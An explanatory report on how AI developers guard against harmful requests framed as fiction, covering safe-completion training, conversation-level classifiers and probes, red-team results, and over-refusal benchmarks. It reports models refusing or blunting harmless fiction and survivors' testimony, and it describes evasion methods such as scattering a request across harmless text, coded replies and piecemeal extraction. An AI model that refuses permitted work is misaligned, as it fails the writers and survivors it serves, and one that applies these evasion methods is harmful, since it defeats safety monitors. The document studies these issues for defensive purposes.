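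According to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), the companies say they have strengthened their safeguards since the test. They also object that GAO had no control group to show whether people could have found the same material with a search engine. GAO agrees that the information wasn't new, but says the chatbots turned it into plans within hours rather than weeks or months. The objection matters when judging replies by their effect, because what a reply enables depends on what the person could have done without it.

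### Limiting what a reply contains

OpenAI calls its method *safe-completion training*. Its older training taught models to either help or refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* shows the weakness of this with two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model o3, which had the older training, fully answered the more neutrally worded prompt and refused the other. GPT-5, which had the new training, withheld the details even in response to the more neutral prompt, and instead suggested safety standards to consult and offered a generic circuit template without numbers.

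The training has two stages. The model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, an answer that stays general, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then gives each reply the reward

r = h × s

where h is how helpful the reply is and s is how well it complies with the safety policy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A reply can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering a good alternative. The table shows made-up scores for three replies to the sixth turn of Daniel's story, in which the user asks when the physiotherapist works.

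| Reply | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her real working days | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| A flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| The finished scene, with invented days | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

The finished scene scores highest, and the model doesn't have to judge whether the user is a stalker. But multiplying the scores also lets extra helpfulness make up for a little risk. A scene that included the clinic's real opening hours might score 0.95 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety, which gives 0.855, more than the completely safe scene. The formula penalizes serious violations heavily but small ones only slightly, which is a weakness when someone is collecting a harmful answer in small pieces.

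For wrongdoing, the policy prohibits *meaningful facilitation*, meaning replies that would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. The model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, for example, but not targeted instructions. The overview is often all a thriller needs. The user's purpose still matters, however. If a user says he wants to blow up a building, the model should refuse him even general information that the policy would otherwise allow. In a story, the model must therefore distinguish a user who says this from a character who says it.

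OpenAI's researchers tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users about sensitive subjects and had a language model grade the replies. GPT-5 gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Those two models differ in many ways, so the researchers also trained a pair of models that differed only in their safety training. There, the new method made replies to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same elsewhere, apart from a small decline on malicious prompts about illicit behavior.

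Outside reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy then compared the old and new methods' replies on illicit behavior, using prompts from a sample of 2,000. They rated 90% of the new method's replies safe, compared with 87% of the old method's. The new method's reply was more helpful in 53% of their comparisons, and the old method's in 30%. This is an improvement, but the reviewers still considered about one in ten of the new method's replies unsafe.

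On malicious prompts, the automatic grader's helpfulness score rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Much of this rise may come from how the scale scores refusals. A flat refusal scores 1, a refusal with safety advice scores 2, and one with concrete alternatives can score 3, so a model can gain a point or two by refusing more constructively.

The new method's failures also tend to be less serious. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The method doesn't need a second model to check each reply, but a company has to retrain its chat model to use it.

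### Reading the reply in its conversation

Anthropic runs separate classifiers alongside the chat model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, in which one classifier checked the user's input and another checked the output without seeing the input. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in that design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through a longer, harmless-looking text, or get the model to answer in coded language that made sense only next to the request. These attacks also made the model less capable. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other.

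The new design uses an *exchange classifier*, which checks the prompt and then keeps checking the reply as the model writes it, with the conversation as context. The context helps clarify what the reply means, and the classifier doesn't need to infer why the user wants it. This improves on judging the reply apart from the story, because some replies look harmless until they are read with the request.

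Running a large classifier on every reply is expensive. Anthropic's final system therefore starts with a *linear probe*, a simple formula that scores the internal activations that the chat model computes anyway. The probe adds almost no cost. When its score is high enough, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

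z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

A false alarm from the probe usually adds only a little computation, because it triggers a second check rather than an immediate refusal.

The probe has to judge a reply before it has the ending, the same difficulty that setups and payoffs pose for any detector. Its training labels apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange may start with exactly the same words as a harmless one. Ordinary training would push the probe to rate that shared beginning as 50% likely to be harmful. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the error at each token t by a weight,

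w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ exp(z̄_k/τ)

where z̄_t is the probe's average score over the latest 16 tokens, the sum runs over all the positions k that the probe scores, and τ is a constant, which they set to 1. Tokens that the probe rates as clearly harmless get very little weight. The probe can therefore rate an innocent beginning as innocent and raise its score when something harmful appears. A confident false alarm gets a lot of weight, so training penalizes it heavily. The averaging also stops one alarming word from setting off the probe, which ought to help with grim fiction, although the experiments were about weapons.

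Paid testers tried to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The table compares four systems, with the amount of computation scaled so that the first version equals 100.

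| System | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The drop in cost is the clearest result. The improvement in security is less certain because there were so few vulnerabilities. If the final system were as easy to beat as the first version, it would still do this well by luck about 15% of the time. But other evidence favors the final system. Four methods got answers of that quality to all eight questions from the first version, and none did from the final one.

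The paper compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that the earlier paper reported for the first version. But in the paper's own comparison, the first version's rate was 0.073%, so the improvement is much smaller, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. A refusal rate also differs from a false-positive rate, because some refusals are correct. And since most users never mention weapons, a novelist writing about a biological attack could be refused far more often than one time in 2,000.

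### Where judging the effect falls short

Judging the reply works unusually well for weapons, because detailed instructions for making one are dangerous in almost anyone's hands. It works less well when a story does harm through its message. A hateful story made of panels that are each harmless contains no instructions to extract. A company can still consider what the finished story would lead readers to believe, but that requires interpreting the story, which judging the reply was supposed to avoid.

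Replies that are harmless individually can also be dangerous together. For example, if a safeguard allows any reply that supplies less than a tenth of what an attack requires, eleven such replies could supply all of it.

Something like this may have happened in GAO's test. According to Brinsa, OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found that only three fell short of its current policy. Brinsa takes this to mean that the answers pass individually but the conversation as a whole fails. That may be right, but the three bad responses may instead have contained the crucial information, and blocking them would then have been enough. To find out, someone could delete those three and ask GAO's experts whether the rest still amounts to a viable plan.

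An exchange classifier can help if all the pieces are in one conversation, because it evaluates each new reply in the context of the earlier ones. For separate sessions, a company could use something like Isak and Dressman's checklist to assess the combined effect of everything the assistant has supplied to a user, regardless of the user's stated purpose. But the company would have to keep records of what people asked for, so it would lose the privacy advantage of judging a single reply.

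The hardest cases are those in which the same reply would help one user and endanger somebody through another. The physiotherapist's working days are useful to a patient, mildly useful to a novelist and dangerous in the hands of a stalker. Let p be the probability that the person asking is a stalker, H the expected harm if a stalker gets the answer, and B the benefit to anyone else. Withholding the answer is better on balance when

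p × H > (1 − p) × B

The effect of the reply depends on p, the estimated probability that the user has a harmful purpose. The company should withhold a nerve agent recipe even if p is tiny, because the potential harm, H, is so large. For most questions about locks or poisons in a detective story, H is small as long as the answer stays general, so the company can answer without worrying much about p.

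Revealing the working days to a stalker would do great harm (H), while the benefit to a novelist (B) is small because invented days would serve almost as well. If H is 10,000 times B, withholding is better whenever more than about one sender in 10,000 is a stalker. The safeguard needs only a rough estimate of how common stalkers are among people who send such a conversation, and doesn't have to decide whether this user is one. The earlier turns still matter to a safeguard that judges only the reply, because they change both the share of stalkers (p) and B. Someone who asks the same question without the story is probably a patient, so p is lower and B is higher.

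The formula also helps explain why OpenAI's policy makes an exception for stated intent. Once a user says he wants to hurt someone, p is close to 1, and even general information may do more harm than good. The exception applies only to people who admit their intent, but it does little harm to honest users as long as the model doesn't mistake a villain's dialogue for the user's own intent.

### What the developers' rules say about fiction

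OpenAI's and Anthropic's written rules use both tests. In OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, the rule against detailed steps for illicit or dangerous activities is a test of effect, because working steps are just as usable when a character recites them. The rule against praising violent extremism also applies to the text, but to its message rather than any instructions in it. Neither rule requires the model to work out why the user wants the story.

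In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five underlying values, including harm minimization and faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of what a model does. This again judges a model's actions by their effects, but a new subsection also considers purpose. It explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand people's intentions.

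The subsection is mainly about giving people what they want, not about suspecting them. But the same evidence could help with both, because remembered drafts suggest that a user really is a novelist. A writer with a new account has no remembered drafts to support her claim.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice, so the treatment of fiction has probably not changed much. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Daniel's sixth turn is a difficult case because an ordinary-looking answer could foreseeably lead to a man waiting outside the clinic on the right day.

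Anthropic gives the user's purpose a more explicit role in fiction. Claude has to weigh the story's value against the chance that someone is using it as a shield, and can estimate that chance by imagining 1,000 people sending the same message. The reply's effect also matters, because sufficiently severe harm can justify a refusal even if almost every sender is honest.

The constitution doesn't fully apply to some of Anthropic's specialized models. The company's weapons classifiers also work separately from Claude's judgment. Even if Claude decides that a user is a sincere novelist and starts writing the scene, the classifiers could stop the reply if it turned into usable instructions for a biological weapon. The published system has no such classifier for Daniel's story, so Claude would have to decide about the physiotherapist's working days.

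## False alarms on legitimate fiction

Any safeguard that can detect a stalker's intent in a story will sometimes flag a novelist's work. Thrillers often contain a grievance, a target and a plan, which a detector treats as signs of harmful intent. Survivors' testimony can seem even more suspicious because it describes real people and gives exact dates and places.

A company can flag a conversation and still help with it, so a false alarm doesn't have to end in a refusal. *Over-refusal* means turning down a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. A chat model can do this without any detector.

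### Tests made of short prompts

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), and 200 unsafe questions made through small edits, such as changing the process to a person. Using both sets shows whether a model does well on the unsafe questions simply by refusing everything. Llama 2 with its original instructions fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 22%. Röttger and colleagues think that models overreact to particular words. One Mistral model refused, on ethical grounds, to help a film director blow up a fake hospital.

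By 2024, Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all the safe questions, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues built a larger and harder test, *OR-Bench* (2024). One language model wrote toxic requests and rewrote each as five borderline ones, and three other models voted on which of those were safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that at least three leading models had refused. Across 32 models, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones (rank correlation 0.89).

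The vote let some toxic prompts through, and Cui and colleagues estimate that these could make up as much as 1.8% of the prompts that passed. That would be 1,440 of the 80,000, which is more than the whole hard subset, and selecting prompts that models refuse would tend to concentrate the toxic ones in that subset. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which still uses both tests, takes a manually filtered set of 962 prompts from OR-Bench.

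An, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Pseudo-Harmful Prompt Generation for Evaluating False Refusals in Large Language Models*, labeled 2,069 of the prompts in their test, PHTest, as harmless and 1,191 as controversial. A prompt is harmless if the user's intention is innocent in most cases, and controversial if there is a real chance that it isn't, or if people disagree about what counts as harm. They argue that refusing a harmless prompt is a bug, whereas refusing a controversial one reflects the developer's preferences. By these definitions, the first three turns of Daniel's story are harmless, and the question about a real woman's working days is controversial. The labels also make progress easier to interpret. Between Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Sonnet, refusals fell from 70% to 34% on harmless prompts but only from 87% to 62% on controversial ones.

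These tests provide little evidence about long fiction. Every XSTest prompt is a single sentence. When the model that rewrote prompts for OR-Bench kept turning crimes into movie scenes, Cui and colleagues told it to avoid fictional framing, which excluded many of the requests a novelist would make. The gap carries over into training because Miah and colleagues built TRACE's sensitive but harmless conversations from OR-Bench prompts, adding up to three earlier user turns to each.

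A short prompt also gives a detector only one chance to raise a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 63% of harmless 100-turn conversations at least once. Short prompts mostly test whether a model flags harmless text because of a single word. A detector of distributed intent can also raise a false alarm by connecting unrelated details, and a single sentence rarely contains enough details to test for this.

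### Role-play, villains and testimony

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to fiction. One of its tests includes 35 safe role-play prompts, such as asking a mage how to kill with dream magic. DeepSeek-R1 refused none of them, while Qwen2-VL, a small model that reads both images and text, fully or partly refused 57%. The paper's text gives 57% as Qwen2-VL's refusal rate on all the safe prompts, but its results table gives 27%.

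Another test has 30 scenarios, some set in invented worlds, each with 20 prompts that are harmless within the scenario. DeepSeek-R1 fully complied with 70% of the first five prompts but only 56% of all 20, which works out to about 51% of the last 15. Yuan, Nie and colleagues think that the model's answers drift from what the scenario calls for, and that this drift grows as the model reads its own earlier answers. Their design suggests a simpler reason. As they describe it, the model received the scenario only at the first turn, and after that only the new prompt and its own last four answers. By turn 20, its input may no longer have shown that the story was set in a magical world. A detector that keeps only recent turns could lose the setting of a long novel in the same way and flag harmless passages.

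Those models are old, but stronger ones still refuse harmless fiction. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, 2026) tested models on designing interactive stories. Claude Fable 5 repeatedly blocked four harmless prompts as "violative cyber content," and GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Some refusals went away when the researchers repeated the request, and others only when they added that the content was fictitious, which a dishonest user could also say.

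A model can also agree to write a villain but write a weak one, which a test of over-refusal would count as full compliance. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had models play 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, and used language models to score how well each performance fitted the character. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Models often replaced subtle malice with plain aggression.

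The loss is modest, since the gap between paragons and villains is about equal to the scoring formula's deduction for one extra minor inconsistency. Yi, Jiang and colleagues attribute the loss to safety training. That is plausible, but they didn't compare the same model with and without it. The largest drop comes between flawed heroes and egoists, who aren't especially dangerous, so the cause may be a general tendency to be nice.

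Writers' reports fit these findings but can't show how common the problem is, because people whose stories go through have no reason to post about it. According to The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), users reported that Google's Gemini app blocked ordinary creative writing after an update in late August. The article is unsigned, relies heavily on forum posts, and gives two dates for one of them, the later of which is after the article was published. It is decent evidence that people complained but doesn't reliably show what Google changed. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, a writer makes a similar complaint about filters that erase whole responses. In *第1350回『AIに拒否される』* (2026), a diary entry about being refused by AI, the Japanese novelist タカハシＵ太 says that explaining that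 a question is for fiction doesn't help.

The most serious complaint concerns testimony. The post *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering* describes an app that turns rape survivors' accounts into reports for police, lawyers or therapists. Its developers say it worked until a new version of Gemini came out. According to Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support*, the update appeared to disable the settings that control the safety filters. A novelist can often accept a vaguer scene, but a survivor's report to the police has to describe the violence.

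### When almost everyone is honest

The monitor that read the prompts for picture stories had a recall of 97.3% and a false-positive rate of 1.82%. Suppose a company runs a detector with those rates on 1,000,000 sessions, of which 1,000 are harmful, and sends every flagged session to a second detector with an assumed recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%.

| | First check | Both checks, if independent |
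|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions flagged | 973 | 876 |
| Honest sessions flagged | about 18,180 | 364 |
| Precision | 5% | 71% |

After the first check, 19 of every 20 flagged users are honest. The second check seems to solve most of this problem, but it misses another 97 harmful sessions.

Real checks would do worse than this, because their mistakes aren't independent. The second detector may flag only 2% of all honest sessions, but a similar model has already flagged the 18,180 it receives. If it wrongly flagged half of them, about 9,090 false alarms would remain and precision would be only 9%.

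Similar models share mistakes. In Koenitz and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5, which was rating the other models' work, refused to rate one puzzle for the same reason that Fable 5 had refused to write some. An, Zhu and colleagues generated prompts to make open models such as Llama 2 refuse, and some of them also made closed models from other companies refuse. Even unrelated models will tend to wrongly flag the same thrillers, because those stories contain a motive and a plan. A second check therefore helps most when it uses different evidence, for example by judging the assistant's reply after the first check has judged the user's prompts.

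The 1.82% is also based on only two errors in 110 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.5% to 6.4%. Over that range, the first check in the example would raise between 5,000 false alarms, with 16% precision, and 64,000, with 1.5% precision.

The false alarms would also be unevenly distributed. If dark fiction made up 1% of honest sessions but a quarter of the false alarms, the detector would flag about 45% of honest dark fiction sessions and 1.4% of other honest sessions. The product could be nearly useless for crime writers even if the average false alarm rate looked tolerable to the company.

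### What to do after a flag

The gentlest response is to ask what the user is working on. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) measured how much honest users gain by explaining themselves. They paired 398 harmful-sounding requests with innocent purposes, simulated conversations with 14 models, and used checklists to record how much of the needed information each user got. The models' first replies supplied 11% to 38% of it on average. When users explained their purpose, the total rose to 37% to 75%. Users who argued with a refusal without explaining anything got less helpful replies.

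Clarification can also lead a model to give away too much. The share of conversations with at least one harmful reply rose from 4% to 22% for GPT-5.4 and from 9% to 65% for Qwen3-Next-80B, but only from 8% to 12% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Part of the rise comes from comparing one reply with several, which give more chances for a harmful one. All the simulated users had innocent purposes, but a stalker could give the same explanations, and other people would be the ones at risk if the assistant believed him. If the user explains the novel convincingly, the assistant should therefore help more with the story but still not provide the physiotherapist's real timetable.

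A second option is to answer with less detail. An honest writer's scene then loses some realism, though often not much. The assistant should say what it has left out, or the writer may waste time trying to fix a scene that the assistant made vague on purpose.

The user bears the whole burden of a refusal. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 72% of GPT-4o's 144 refusals without a reason had identical wording, while newer models tend to give reasons. An explanation lets a novelist fix the problem, for example by inventing a clinic instead of using a real one. It also gives a dishonest user a hint about what to disguise, but he can't disguise much if he needs a fact about a real woman. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) asked 22 creative writers about refusals of innocuous requests and suggests that some refusals could help writers. But those refusals didn't come from suspicion of the writer, so the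 suggestion doesn't excuse false alarms.

The company can also send the session to a human reviewer, which costs money and intrudes on the user's privacy. At ten minutes per session, reviewing the flags from the first check in the example would take about 3,200 hours, nearly all of it spent reading honest people's conversations, including unpublished drafts. A reviewer who reads only Daniel's six turns can't tell a novelist from a stalker any better than a model can. Human review makes more sense before a serious step, such as closing an account, and when the reviewer has other evidence.

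### How sure is sure enough

The right threshold depends on the harm and on what the company will do about it. It comes from the same comparison of harm and benefit as the decision to withhold the timetable. If H is the harm that acting would prevent and C the cost of taking the same action against an honest user, acting is better on balance when the probability q that a flagged session is harmful satisfies

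q > C/(C + H)

After the first check in the example, q is about 5%, so acting is worthwhile if H is more than about 19 times C. An invented timetable hardly affects a novelist's work, so a single flag is enough reason to use one. She could lose months of work if the company closes her account, so it should be much surer before doing that. The company should refuse to give instructions that would help someone build a biological weapon even when q is far below 5%.

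A single threshold for all harms and responses would therefore be a mistake, because it would either let through some of the worst requests or treat ordinary crime writers as possible terrorists.

Companies can also reduce false alarms without moving the threshold. Yuan, Nie and colleagues tried several ways to stop models from overreacting to alarming words. Llama 2 13B originally complied with 86.8% of safe prompts and 28.5% of unsafe ones. Steering its attention away from the alarming words raised these figures to 96.4% and 44.0%. Having a language model reword the prompts raised them to 97.5% and 32.0%, a better result than steering for both safe and unsafe prompts. The model is very old, but the comparison shows that some ways of reducing false alarms weaken safety less than others.

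### A fair test

A fair test set would pair long, dark, legitimate stories with harmful versions that closely resemble them. The small edits in XSTest are a good model, but they would have to be applied to whole conversations. For example, two versions of Daniel's story could be identical until the last turn, where one user asks for any plausible working day and the other asks for the real working days. A detector that reacts to stalking as a subject would flag both versions.

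In some pairs, the text should be identical, with one copy sent by a novelist and the other by a volunteer told to find out the timetable. No detector could tell these copies apart from the text alone, so the test should score what the senders receive. The best result would be that both receive a good scene that doesn't reveal the real timetable.

The legitimate stories should come from human writers and include war fiction, villains who narrate their own crimes, and survivors' testimony, used with their consent. Harmless conversations written by a model would make the test too easy, as they did for the detector that used gradients. Writers should also judge whether the replies are usable, because a count of refusals would miss replies that soften a villain. Annotators could label unclear cases separately, as in PHTest, so that the test doesn't count a developer's caution about them as a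 clear error.

The test would also have to be large. Estimating a false-positive rate near 1.82% to within half a percentage point takes about 2,700 independent legitimate stories. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such stories with no false alarms. Translations of the same story, or new versions with different names, wouldn't count as independent.
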